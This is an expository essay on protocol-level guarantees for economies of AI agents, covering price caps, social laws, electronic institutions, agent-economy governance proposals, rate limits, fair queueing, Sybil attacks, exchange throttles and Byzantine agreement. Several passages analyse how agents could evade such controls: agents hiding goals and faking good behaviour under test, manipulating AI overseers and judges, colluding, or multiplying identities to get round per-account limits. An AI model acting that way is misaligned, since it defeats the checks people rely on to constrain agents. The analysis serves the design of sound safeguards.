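# Guaranteeing the rules of interaction instead of certifying each AI agent

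## What it means to guarantee a protocol instead of a participant

AI agents have begun to buy, sell, negotiate and share services with agents that belong to others. An *agent* here is an AI system that interacts with others on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*. Agents interact through a *protocol*, a set of rules that fixes which actions participants may take, in what order, and with what consequences. Auction formats, committee voting rules and the terms of an online marketplace are all protocols. To make these interactions turn out well, people can examine each agent, or they can choose a protocol under which some property holds for a wide range of agents, including ones nobody has examined. Research on choosing protocols comes from economics, distributed computing and a branch of AI that has studied societies of programs since the early 1990s.

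### Two pricing programs and one book

In the spring of 2011, a postdoc in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, which Eisen posted on 22 April according to Gregory (2011, *The Genetics of Book Price Design*), describes how he followed the listings daily until he could predict them. Once a day one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

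If bordeebook's price is *b* at the end of one round, profnath then sets its price to 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook sets its next price to 1.270589 × 0.9983*b*, or about 1.2684*b*. The price therefore grows by 26.84% a round and doubles in just under three rounds. Early in the period when Eisen was watching, the more expensive copy was priced at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds multiply that by 6.70 to give roughly $23,698,700, within fifty dollars of the $23,698,655.93 peak he recorded on 18 April. Somebody evidently noticed the next day, because profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The same two rules would have brought the price back to $23 million in only 51 rounds.

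Neither program's pricing was odd by itself. Profnath's slightly undercut the competition. Bordeebook's added a margin because, Eisen guesses, the seller had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in. Against a seller with a fixed price of $50, profnath's program would settle immediately at about $49.92 and bordeebook's at about $63.53.

Now suppose that Amazon's listing software had refused any price above $1,000. The software would then be an *enforcement point*, a component that every action must pass through and that can refuse it. We can prove that no listing would ever exceed $1,000. The listings start below the cap, and each attempted change either passes the check, so the new price is at most $1,000, or fails it, so the old price stands, which was already at most $1,000. This proof does not depend on how the sellers' programs work or how many sellers there are. With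 the actual multipliers and a start at $134.97, the climb would stop after eight rounds, with bordeebook at $904.41 and profnath at $902.87. The software would refuse bordeebook's next proposal, about $1,147.

A $1,000 price cap is a real guarantee but a rather crude one. It still allows a price of $900, which is far too high for this book, and it shuts out a rare volume worth $1,200. It also covers only the listed price. The sellers charged $3.99 for shipping on top, and a seller who reached the cap could try to recover the difference by raising that charge, unless the platform capped shipping too.

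### Why a certificate for one agent depends on the others

A tester could have run profnath's program against a hundred sellers with fixed prices and found nothing wrong. Against a copy of itself, the program would have lowered its price by 0.34% a round, halving it about every 204 rounds. Against bordeebook's program, it produced the spiral. Prices rise when the product of the two programs' multipliers exceeds one, so inspecting only one program can't reveal whether they will rise.

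There is a fair reply here. Eisen remarks that neither program had a built-in sanity check, and a certifier could have insisted on one. In this case a single careful seller would have been enough: had profnath's program carried its own ceiling, bordeebook's price would have stopped at 1.27 times that ceiling. But two uncertified sellers would have carried on, and a marketplace open to everyone will have plenty of those. (The wider case for certifying agents comes up again with pricing agents that learn to collude.)

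The difficulty grows when the participants learn. An *adaptive agent* changes its behaviour in response to the rules and the other participants. The two booksellers' programs reacted to each other's prices, but their multipliers stayed fixed. An adaptive seller would find the $1,000 ceiling within days and might price just below it, or raise its shipping fee instead. A certificate for such an agent describes only how it behaved with the participants and rules present during testing. The cap doesn't need to be revised when the sellers change, although their response to it may make it less useful.

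### Four strengths of guarantee

Guarantees about protocols differ in how much they take for granted about whoever turns up.

The price cap gives an *unconditional guarantee*, a property that holds whatever the participants do, provided the enforcement point works. The cap holds even if sellers are careless or malicious, if they collude, or if one of them runs fifty accounts. Trust shifts from the sellers to the platform, whose software must check every listing and whose owner must leave the check switched on.

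A *threshold guarantee* holds as long as no more than a stated number or share of participants misbehave. If seven programs decide by majority vote whether a payment went through, three liars cannot overturn four honest programs that agree, but four liars could. This is true whatever the liars want and however clever they are, but someone must be able to count the participants, because a liar who opens four accounts could cast four votes. Opening several accounts to evade a rule applied per account is known as using *false identities*, or a Sybil attack.

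Under an *incentive guarantee*, the property holds if each participant does what is best for itself, because the rules make the intended action best whatever the others do. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. Such an auction is a *mechanism*, a protocol that turns participants' reports or actions into an allocation and payments. This guarantee requires much stronger assumptions about participants, who must know their own interest and pursue it competently and independently of one another. It does not cover a program that miscalculates or a principal willing to lose money to hurt a rival.

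An *equilibrium guarantee* is weaker still. It is a proof that the intended outcome is stable once reached, but it does not exclude other stable outcomes. For example, everyone driving on the right is stable because nobody gains by being the only driver on the left, but everyone driving on the left is stable for the same reason. Each participant therefore has reason to comply only if it expects the others to comply.

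Some of the recent literature blurs the difference between the last two guarantees, which is clearer when they are stated formally. Let *u*(*a*, *o*) be the payoff to one participant who takes action *a* while the others take actions *o*, with a star marking the intended actions. An incentive guarantee requires *u*(*a\**, *o*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *o*) for every alternative *a* and every *o*. An equilibrium guarantee requires the inequality only at *o* = *o\**, when everyone else already complies. Both consider only what one participant could gain by deviating alone, so they don't cover *collusion*, where several participants deviate together to benefit some at the expense of others.

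This is not a ranking from best to worst. An enforcement point can check whether a number is below 1,000, but not whether the item went to the person who values it most. Only the bidders know that, so a designer who wants that outcome has to rely on incentives.

### Social laws, rules of encounter and electronic institutions

The problem is older than language models. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would do little else. The paper proposes *social laws*, constraints that every programmer accepts in advance, such as "keep to the right of the path".

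Their simplest traffic law illustrates what can be proved about such a law and what the proof assumes. It applies to robots that cannot sense each other on a grid of *n* by *n* cells, with *n* even. Every robot follows the same closed, snake-like loop through all the cells, moving one cell per time step without stopping. Because all the robots advance together, the gaps between them never change, and robots that start on different cells never collide. The loop has *n*² cells, so a robot reaches any target within *n*² steps. But the detours can be absurdly long. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot whose target lies one cell behind it travels 9,999 steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore designed another law for robots that can see their immediate neighbours, with one-way lanes and first-come priority at junctions, which allows near-optimal routes.

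Their theorem holds "provided that all programmers abide by the law". If one robot stops on the loop, the robot behind it keeps moving and they collide. In the terms above, this is a threshold guarantee with a threshold of zero. Tennenholtz (1998) himself addressed this weakness, noting that obeying some laws may be irrational if each agent has a different designer, and that the theory had so far neglected whether its laws were stable.

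*Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) proposes conventions for automated negotiation among self-interested computers. The machines come from different manufacturers, serve different customers and help one another only when they benefit from it. Designers cannot rewrite a competitor's program, but they can agree on negotiation rules under which an honest, simple program does as well as a devious one. This approach applies the incentive guarantee from economics to software, and it keeps the economists' assumption that participants respond sensibly to incentives.

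Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, assumed far less about the members of a group, whom they treated "simply as sources of messages, and targets for them". Each member gets a controller, a trusted piece of software that sits between the member and the network, keeps a small record about that member, and passes, changes or blocks every message according to a law shared by the whole group. Their running example is a database that many clients use. A regulator issues budgets, each query uses up one unit, and a client with no budget cannot send a query. Clients may give units to each other, but doing so creates no new ones, so the total number of queries can never exceed the total budget issued, even if clients misbehave.

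Since the ruling on a message depends only on the message and on the sender's or receiver's own record, the controllers need no central coordinator, which would become a bottleneck as the group grew. Membership is voluntary, so an agent can avoid the law by staying out, but the database accepts queries only from members. Minsky and Ungureanu deal in this paper with inadvertent violations, such as bugs, and leave malicious ones to separate work on security. A controller that runs on its client's own machine provides fairly weak enforcement if the client is hostile. Designers of present-day agent software use a similar component inside a single system. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends a design in which a language model may propose any action, but a gateway checks each call to an outside tool and refuses those that break policy.

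Researchers on *electronic institutions*, software environments that use explicit norms to regulate how independently built agents interact, asked what should happen when an agent tries to break a rule. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum distinguish *regimentation*, which makes the violation impossible, from *enforcement*, which leaves it possible but attaches a reaction to it. In their chess example, an electronic board does not accept an attempt to move a rook like a bishop, whereas on a wooden board a player can make the move and a referee then orders the piece back. AMELI, a platform for running electronic institutions, uses regimentation by pairing every agent with a "governor" that lets only permitted actions through.

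Regimentation by a sound enforcement point yields an unconditional guarantee, but it can be impractical. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making every addressee open the parcel in front of the courier, and nobody would want to use it. More fundamentally, many rules concern things no gateway can detect. Grossi and colleagues give an example from the Spanish organ-transplant system, where an organisation must not use racial data when it allocates organs. No filter on messages can establish what went into a decision, so the institution adds rules that inspectors make random checks and that offending hospitals pay a fine. Message filters can't enforce a ban on collusion either, since a colluding seller submits a valid price.

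Enforcement leads to a regress. An inspector might ignore the rule about inspections, so that rule also needs regimentation or enforcement. Human institutions add several levels of enforcement (referee, contest committee, appeal) and eventually stop. Grossi and colleagues thought one level would be enough for software, because the designer of the institution also programs the referee. They added in a footnote that this might change if electronic institutions one day hired outside agents as enforcers.

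### Proposals for economies of AI agents

Three recent proposals revive this programme for agents built on language models. They differ in what they would guarantee, and even more in whether anyone could guarantee it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues for protecting the human economy from crises that start among agents. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, and discusses how *permeable* it is, meaning how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people cannot supervise them in real time, so the guardrails have to be in place beforehand. One suggestion is to give agents a special currency and control its exchange into ordinary money, so that a collapse in the agents' markets does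 not immediately empty people's bank accounts.

This proposal offers the weakest guarantee of the three, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge its limits. A fully sealed sandbox would be useless, so the insulation can only be partial. No single actor controls how permeable it is, either. Amazon could cap the price of a book because every listing passes through Amazon's software. No comparable gate stands between all agent markets and the rest of the economy, and many firms and governments would have to act together to build one. Without that coordination, Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to arise by accident.

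A few months later, an overlapping group considered the combined capabilities of agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper warns that general intelligence might first emerge across many specialised agents that delegate tasks to each other, while most safety methods examine one model at a time. It argues that harmful collective behaviour may not be predictable from the known properties of the individual agents. It therefore proposes controlling the conduct of the whole network through four layers: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring with human overseers, and external regulation.

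Market design comes first, and it mixes regimentation with enforcement. The regimented rules let an agent registered as a data analyst reach only the tools and databases for that role, and they admit no agent without a cryptographic identity tied to a legally identified owner. Other rules work through prices. An agent that writes to a shared database would pay a fee that rises with redundancy, so adding text that is 95% duplicate would cost much more than adding new, verifiable information. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would deposit a bond and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found its conduct malicious or negligent. The design also includes circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges.

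The result is weaker than the emphasis on market structure suggests. Tomašev and colleagues say that the market layer depends on the properties of the agents in it, and they would admit only agents that meet standards of alignment, robustness and interruptibility. This brings back certification of participants as an entry condition. The AI overseers and the "AI judges" that would decide whether a contract has been fulfilled are also the hired enforcers of Grossi and colleagues' footnote. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that other agents can try to manipulate these overseers and judges, which restarts the regress that a trustworthy referee was supposed to end.

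Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, respond to the DeepMind proposal with a more specific design. They assume that agents may have hidden goals and may fake good behaviour under test, and they place the rules entirely outside the agents. A public document, the manifest, lists the forbidden conduct and the penalties. A "governance graph" lists the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. An Oracle reads public records of what agents did and flags violations, and a Controller applies the listed penalty. Whoever operates the Oracle and the Controller must guarantee that agents gain more by complying with the rules than by breaking them. Regulators can inspect the manifest and the logs.

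The central derivation assumes that an agent can gain at most *g* by breaking the rules while all the others comply. If every violation carries a sanction *S* greater than *g*, a violator ends up with less than it would have had by complying, so no agent wants to be the first to deviate. Pierucci and colleagues describe the aim as making compliance each agent's dominant strategy, which would be an incentive guarantee. But because *g* measures the gain from deviating while the others comply, the derivation establishes only an equilibrium guarantee. If half the market is already cheating, the gain from joining in may be larger than *g*, and the calculation does not cover groups that cheat together.

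The derivation also assumes that every violation leads to a sanction. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that tests the framework on simulated firms, drops that assumption. If monitoring leads to a sanction *S* with probability *p*, deterrence requires *pS* to be at least as large as the gain from the violation. When a violation earns $100 and monitors catch one in four, the sanction must be at least $400. An operator can't collect $400 from an account that holds $50 and whose owner can open another. Bonds and verified identities, which look like administrative details in the DeepMind proposal, make it possible to collect a sanction that large.

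Pierucci and colleagues argue for checking rules instead of agents mainly because it scales better. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, whereas an auditor verifies the governance graph once and then only tracks each agent's standing. This argument holds fully for a price cap or a query budget, but only partly for a system of sanctions, because the auditor must also verify that the sanctions exceed the gains from deviation. Those gains depend on who else is in the market, what they can do and how many of them would join in, so the auditor has to repeat that check when the population changes.

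## Rate limits and fair queues

The query budgets in Minsky and Ungureanu's database example run out unless a regulator issues more. A service that runs for years needs a budget that refills automatically, and the usual design is the *token bucket*.

### The token bucket

The service keeps one number for each sender, the count of tokens in an imaginary bucket. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens, and gains *r* tokens a second, but never holds more than *b*. When a request arrives and the bucket contains a token, the service removes the token and lets the request through. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes two gentler options: holding the request back until a token arrives, or letting it through with a mark that lowers its priority. (Marking gives up the bound below, unless a later router drops the marked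 traffic.)

In any period of *t* seconds, at most *b* + *rt* requests pass, because each request that passes uses up one token. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens when the period starts, and at most *rt* more arrive before it ends.

If *r* = 10 per second and *b* = 50, at most 50 + 600 = 650 requests pass in one minute. A sender can reach that figure by waiting until its bucket is full, sending 50 requests at once and then sending 10 a second. A sender that sends a million requests in that minute still gets only 650 through. Over an hour the bound is 36,050, so the burst allowance hardly matters and the average is close to 10 a second.

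The proof doesn't depend on what the sender is or wants, so the guarantee holds for any sender. It assumes that every request passes through the limiter, that the limiter's clock is accurate, and that the limiter correctly identifies which sender's bucket each request should draw from. Most problems come from the last assumption.

The limiter also has to sit in front of whatever it protects. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the example of a customer who installs a 2 Mbps filter at their end of an internet line while somebody sends 8 Mbps of traffic that doesn't slow down when packets are lost. The filter discards three-quarters of the traffic, but all 8 Mbps have already crossed the line. A service makes the same mistake if it runs a compute-heavy model on each request before deciding whether to refuse it.

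### Fair queueing

A token bucket caps a sender's rate even when no one else needs the capacity, so low caps leave capacity idle. With high caps, enough senders together can still overload the service. Fair queueing divides the available capacity among the senders requesting it at that moment.

*On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) considers switches that forward packets in order of arrival. Under that rule, the host that sends the most packets gets the most capacity, so every host has a reason to send more. Packets have a limited lifetime, and in an overloaded switch they wait until it has almost run out, then expire at the next switch. The network can therefore be constantly busy and deliver nothing. Nagle compared this to overgrazing on common land. He thought that appeals to good behaviour break down as the number of players grows, and that orders fail when good behaviour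 is hard to define. He instead proposed changing the rules so that good behaviour is in each host's interest. His switch keeps a separate queue for each host and takes one packet from each non-empty queue in turn, so a host that floods the switch only makes its own queue longer.

Taking turns by packet favours hosts that send long packets. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) describes a way to fix this. Its ideal scheme sends one bit from each queue in turn. Real links send whole packets, so the gateway works out when each packet would finish under the ideal scheme and sends the one with the earliest finish. Suppose a packet of size *P* arrives when the ideal scheme has completed *R* rounds, and the same sender's previous packet has finishing number *F*. The new packet's finishing number is max(*F*, *R*) + *P*. A flooder's packets get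 ever later finishing numbers because each counts from the one before, while a quiet sender's packet counts from the current round and is soon sent. At any moment, the amount a sender has sent differs from the ideal by at most one maximum-size packet.

The goal is a *max-min fair* division. No sender gets more than it requests, and within that limit the smallest share is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. On a single link, each sender gets the smaller of its request and a common level *f*, which is set so that the shares use up the capacity.

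Suppose a link can carry 100 requests a second, and sender D floods it. For the middle column below, we assume that first come, first served gives each sender a share of the link proportional to what it sends.

| Sender | Requests per second | First come, first served | Fair queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 1.9 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 4.6 | 35 |
| D | 1,000 | 92.6 | 35 |

An equal split would give each sender 25. A and B leave 20 of their combined 50 unused, and C and D split that equally, which brings each to 35. If D sends a million requests a second instead of a thousand, the last column doesn't change.

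In general, when *N* senders share a link of capacity *K*, each gets at least *K*/*N* or everything it asked for, whatever the others do. If the level *f* were below *K*/*N* while some sender got less than it asked for, the *N* shares would add up to less than *K*, leaving spare capacity to raise *f*.

Demers and colleagues simulated this case with a file transfer, an interactive session and a source that ignored all congestion and sent at twice the speed of the outgoing line. Under first come, first served, the other two were practically shut out of the link. Under fair queueing, they got their fair shares, and the flooding source got much less than its fair share because the gateway also counted the packets it dropped against that source.

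Fair queueing also changes which programs do well. In another simulation, two file transfers controlled their sending rate crudely and two did so more responsively. The crude pair did better under first come, first served, and the responsive pair did better under fair queueing. Fair queueing therefore gives senders an incentive to behave well, in addition to its unconditional guarantee. The guarantee holds even if nobody responds to the incentive, but efficiency suffers. With only crude senders on an overloaded link, useful throughput under fair queueing was still 12% below the best possible.

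### Relying on senders to slow down

The internet has mostly relied on senders to limit themselves instead. Since the late 1980s, computers that use TCP, its dominant transport protocol, have reduced their sending rate when packets go missing. Floyd (2000) writes in *Congestion Control Principles* that equitable sharing depends on all senders running compatible algorithms. She also warns that a vendor could be tempted to advertise a "faster TCP" that backs off less. Its competitors would follow, and eventually nobody would back off at all.

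In one of Floyd's simulations, three TCP flows share a 1.5 Mbps link with a single flow that never slows down. The last link to that flow's receiver has only about 9% of the shared link's capacity. As the flow's sending rate rises from under 1% of the shared link's capacity to 131%, the three TCP flows fall from 98.5% of the link to 2.4%. The unresponsive flow gains almost nothing, because its delivered traffic levels off at 8.4%. At the highest rate, nearly nine-tenths of the shared link carries packets that the next router discards.

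Fair queueing would hold that sender to a quarter of the link, so it would waste about 17% of the capacity instead of 89%. However, Floyd notes that such scheduling does not reliably prevent the collapse. A sender keeps its fair share even if the packets it sends never arrive, and with many such senders the waste adds up.

Some newer senders have learned their behaviour by trial and error. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) put two flows of the same kind on an emulated 100 Mbps link. With Orca, a partly learned algorithm, one flow repeatedly took more than twice as much bandwidth as the other at one common buffer size, although Orca's designers had argued that it would share fairly. Astraea, whose training objective included fairness, shared well when the round trip took 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range it was trained on, and less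 well at 160 to 200.

Mazilu and colleagues also noticed that the code released with Astraea switches on fair queueing in the test network. Some of the fairness in Astraea's published results may therefore have come from the queue and been wrongly credited to the algorithm.

Hand-written algorithms have problems too. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) reports uneven sharing among many BBR flows on links with small buffers, possibly because BBR's first version keeps sending aggressively despite losses.

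### One sender, a thousand accounts

The bound of 650 requests a minute applies to each bucket, so someone with 1,000 accounts has 1,000 buckets and can send 650,000 requests a minute. Fair queueing has the same weakness. If D splits itself into 97 senders in the example above, 100 queues share 100 requests a second. D then gets 97 and A, B and C get one each, which leaves B and C worse off than they would be without fair queueing.

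Nagle warned in 1985 that a malicious host could fake many source addresses to win a larger share of the bandwidth, but he set this aside as a security problem. Demers and colleagues found a fault in each possible definition of a "user". Counting by program encourages people to run several programs. Counting by source gives a busy file server no more than a laptop. They chose to count by pairs of source and destination, which lets an attacker gain bandwidth by sending junk to many destinations.

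The general result dates from 2002. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether members of a large network can tell, without any central authority, that two strangers are really two. The only direct evidence is a task that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. He proved four limits on such evidence:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest member the network wants to admit can pass for 1,000 members. A puzzle that keeps a cheap phone busy for a minute takes a fast server a fraction of a second.
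- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, even a weak attacker can pass them one after another. At a puzzle a minute, a single phone collects 1,440 identities a day.
- If members accept anyone for whom *q* existing members vouch, then *q* dishonest members can vouch for as many invented ones as they like.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker can show a different identity to each group of *q* and collect a full set of vouchers from every group. With 10,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that makes 1,000 identities.

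To avoid all four, everybody would need nearly equal resources and the whole network would have to test everybody simultaneously. Douceur considered this unrealistic at any large scale, so some authority has to vouch for identities. He pointed out that many systems already rely on one implicitly. For instance, a service that counts users by network address relies on whoever hands out the addresses, and it can lose its protection when the way they are handed out changes.

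### What the remedies cost honest users

The most direct remedy is to attach the limit to a person or firm. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term *identity binding* for authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car to its owner. They cite a man who obtained more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify by generating music automatically and streaming it from fake accounts. A limit on listening per verified person might have stopped him, whereas a limit per account wouldn't have, since he could always add accounts.

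In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest rate-limiting individual agents that suddenly become very active. An owner could evade this limit by creating new agents, so they also want each agent's link to a legal owner to extend to any agents it creates.

Binding agents to real identities reduces honest users' privacy. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could confirm that a real person is behind an agent without naming them. But the intermediary still holds the data and can leak it. Chan and colleagues add that weaker anonymity exposes people to harassment and discourages whistleblowers, and they don't recommend identity binding for every use.

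An operator can require a deposit from each account instead of its owner's name. If the deposit is $100, someone with a thousand accounts must put down $100,000, which the operator returns if nothing goes wrong. At 5% interest, tying up that money costs about $14 a day, so the deposit deters abuse only if somebody can detect and prove it. That may be difficult when each account stays within its own limit. An honest user also has $100 locked up and may lose it to a mistaken ruling.

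A non-refundable fee doesn't depend on detecting abuse. At $5 an account, 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000. This would discourage a prankster but not the Spotify fraudster, because it would have been only 0.05% of his takings. A fee high enough to stop him would also keep out many students and small firms.

A service can make false identities pointless, without checking anyone's identity, by making each account's allowance proportional to its payment. If $100 buys one request a second, then $1,000 buys ten, whether one account pays it all or ten accounts split it. But capacity then goes to whoever has money. Demers and colleagues showed how a fair queue could give some senders larger shares, and remarked that "the truly vexing problem is the politics of assigning the priorities".

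The forum proposal *httpi* tries to soften this by giving every human a free allowance and requiring deposits only from businesses and from people who want more. The free part brings the identity problem straight back, because one person with 1,000 identities has 1,000 free allowances. Its author concedes that people would sell theirs. A commenter objected that the scheme simply assumes "free and reliable identity", and this seems right, although the author can point to existing tools that prove someone holds a passport without revealing whose it is. (False identities also distort some auctions, a problem known as false-name bidding.)

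### A single limit for everyone

A service can avoid the identity problem by putting all traffic through one bucket. At most *b* + *rt* requests then pass, no matter how many accounts there are. This protects the machine, but an attacker can still crowd out honest users. Suppose the limit is 1,000 requests a second, honest users send 500 and an attacker sends 99,500. If the service accepts requests as they come, about five of the 500 honest requests get through each second.

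You can guarantee that the total load stays below a given figure without knowing who is sending it, but guaranteeing each person a share requires someone to count the people entitled to one.

A sensible compromise is to combine a global cap with fair queuing, giving each verified principal its own queue and having all unverified senders share one. An attacker with 1,000 unverified accounts can then crowd out only other unverified users, though these are the people with the most reason to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues propose a related measure, in which an existing service keeps agents' traffic in separate channels from everyone else's, so that a flood of agents would not block human customers.

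### What one permitted request can do

A rate limit caps the total damage a sender can do only if the damage from each request is also capped. If no request can do more than *h* dollars of damage, a sender with one bucket can do at most *h*(*b* + *rt*). With the 650 requests above and a cap of $20 each, that is $13,000 in a minute. Without a cap on *h*, an agent can delete a customer database with a single request, and it will probably have a token for it. A rate limit also slows a loop but doesn't end it, so two scheduling agents stuck answering each other's messages will continue at ten messages a second.

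The remedy is to base the number of tokens an action uses on the quantity that matters. Network operators often remove one token per byte, so a long packet uses more tokens than a short one. Removing one token per dollar turns the same bucket into a spending limit, which is how some payment protocols for agents restrict purchases. But this only works if the size of an action can be read from the request. A purchase request includes the price, but nothing in a request to send an email shows how much harm the email will do.

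### Message limits on exchanges

Exchanges have long dealt with fast programs that belong to strangers. CME Group, which runs the Globex futures market, applies its limits to each *session*, a firm's connection for entering orders. According to CME Group's *Messaging Controls*, the exchange starts rejecting new orders and changes to orders when a session exceeds 500 a second, measured over a three-second window, and disconnects the session above 750. The thresholds for cancellations are 1,000 and 1,500, presumably because a malfunctioning program does less harm by withdrawing orders than by placing them.

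This limit differs slightly from a token bucket because its window opens with the first message and its count returns to zero when the window ends. If the threshold is an average over the window, a session may send 1,500 orders in three seconds. It could send one order, wait, then send 1,499 just before the reset and 1,500 just after it, for a total of nearly 3,000 in a fraction of a second. A token bucket with the same average rate and a capacity of 1,500 would allow about half that. The window still sets an unconditional bound, but that bound is looser than the headline figure.

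A firm with 20 sessions could send 20 times as much. But CME Group can identify the firm behind each session from the session's name, and it supplements the throttle with charges to the firm. It bills $1,000 for each session it has to close for harmful behaviour, up to $10,000 per incident. From May 2021, according to FX News Group's *CME Group to expand Globex Excessive Messaging Threshold*, a firm could also face a $10,000 surcharge if it sent more than 10 million messages in a day and more than 500 for each unit of volume it traded. The surcharge can apply to traffic that the throttle allows, since a single session sending just under 500 orders a second would pass 10 million in under six hours. A separate programme scores firms on their messages relative to volume, but it exempts those that send 50,000 or fewer a day, so small traders can ignore it.

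None of this limits the size of an order, because an order for 5,000 contracts counts as one message, just as an order for one contract does. CME Group's *Market Integrity Controls* therefore lists price limits and automatic pauses alongside the message limits. In answers collected by FIA (2025), a futures industry body, the exchange also describes position limits that it can enforce on each customer account.

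India's rules for retail investors, which took shape in 2025, deal more directly with individuals who run their own trading programs. Finsec Law explains that investors must register any program that exceeds 10 orders a second on an exchange. This threshold determines who faces closer scrutiny, whereas CME's limit is a cap. Slower programs are still visible, because every order that arrives through a broker's programming interface counts as algorithmic and must carry a tag, even at one order a minute, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). The same rule applies to AI agents and simple scripts that trade through such an interface.

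Investors who run their own programs must also connect from a fixed network address, which they may share only with family members. This makes it harder for one person to operate many borrowed accounts, though it somewhat inconveniences everyone else. NSE also bars algorithms from placing market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. A program must state a price for each order, so even an order well within the rate limit cannot execute at a worse price.

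## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

A rate limiter or an exchange is a single component that sees every message. Agents with different owners may have no such component they all trust, so they have to settle some questions among themselves, such as which of two payments came first. In the earlier example of seven programs voting on a payment, four honest programs could outvote three liars, assuming every program saw the same votes. If a liar can send "yes" to some programs and "no" to others, seven programs can withstand only two liars.

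### The Byzantine generals

The standard statement of the problem, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), takes the form of a story about an army. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send anything to anyone. The loyal lieutenants need a procedure that meets two conditions:

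- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Computer scientists now use "Byzantine" for any participant that may misbehave in arbitrary ways, including by telling different people different things.

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Since he can't rule that out, he must attack whenever the commander tells him to. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore split them by sending each a different order. People generally assumed that three processors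 could tolerate one fault until Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed otherwise in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* in 1980.

The bound for larger groups follows from the fact that three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose some procedure let nine generals cope with three traitors. Three generals could then run it by playing three parts each. A single traitor among them would control only three of the nine parts, so the procedure would still work, and three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, three traitors require at least ten generals. In general, a group of *n* participants can withstand *f* faulty members only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

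Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same result. With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on what others passed on to them. Ten generals guarding against three traitors need more than 3,000 messages for one order.

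Lamport and colleagues also showed that with unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order. But the loyal generals must be able to tell when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on delays. On the internet, a computer that doesn't respond may have failed or may just be slow.

### Practical Byzantine fault tolerance

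*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for these conditions. Several computers keep copies of the same data, such as a list of payments, and must process requests in the same order even if some of the computers are faulty. The protocol uses signatures but still needs 3*f* + 1 participants.

If a group has *n* = 10 agents and up to *f* = 3 are faulty, it must be able to proceed with seven replies, because three agents may never reply. But the three missing agents may be honest and slow, in which case three of the seven replies could be false. The four honest replies would still outnumber them. With nine agents, the group would have to proceed with six replies, of which three might be honest and three false.

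One agent acts as leader and assigns each request a place in the order. The others tell everyone which request the leader gave them for that place. When an agent has matching messages from seven agents, counting itself and the leader, it announces that it is ready to commit. Once it has seven matching announcements, it carries out the request. The client accepts a result when four agents have returned it, since at most three can be lying. If the leader stalls or contradicts itself, the others replace it.

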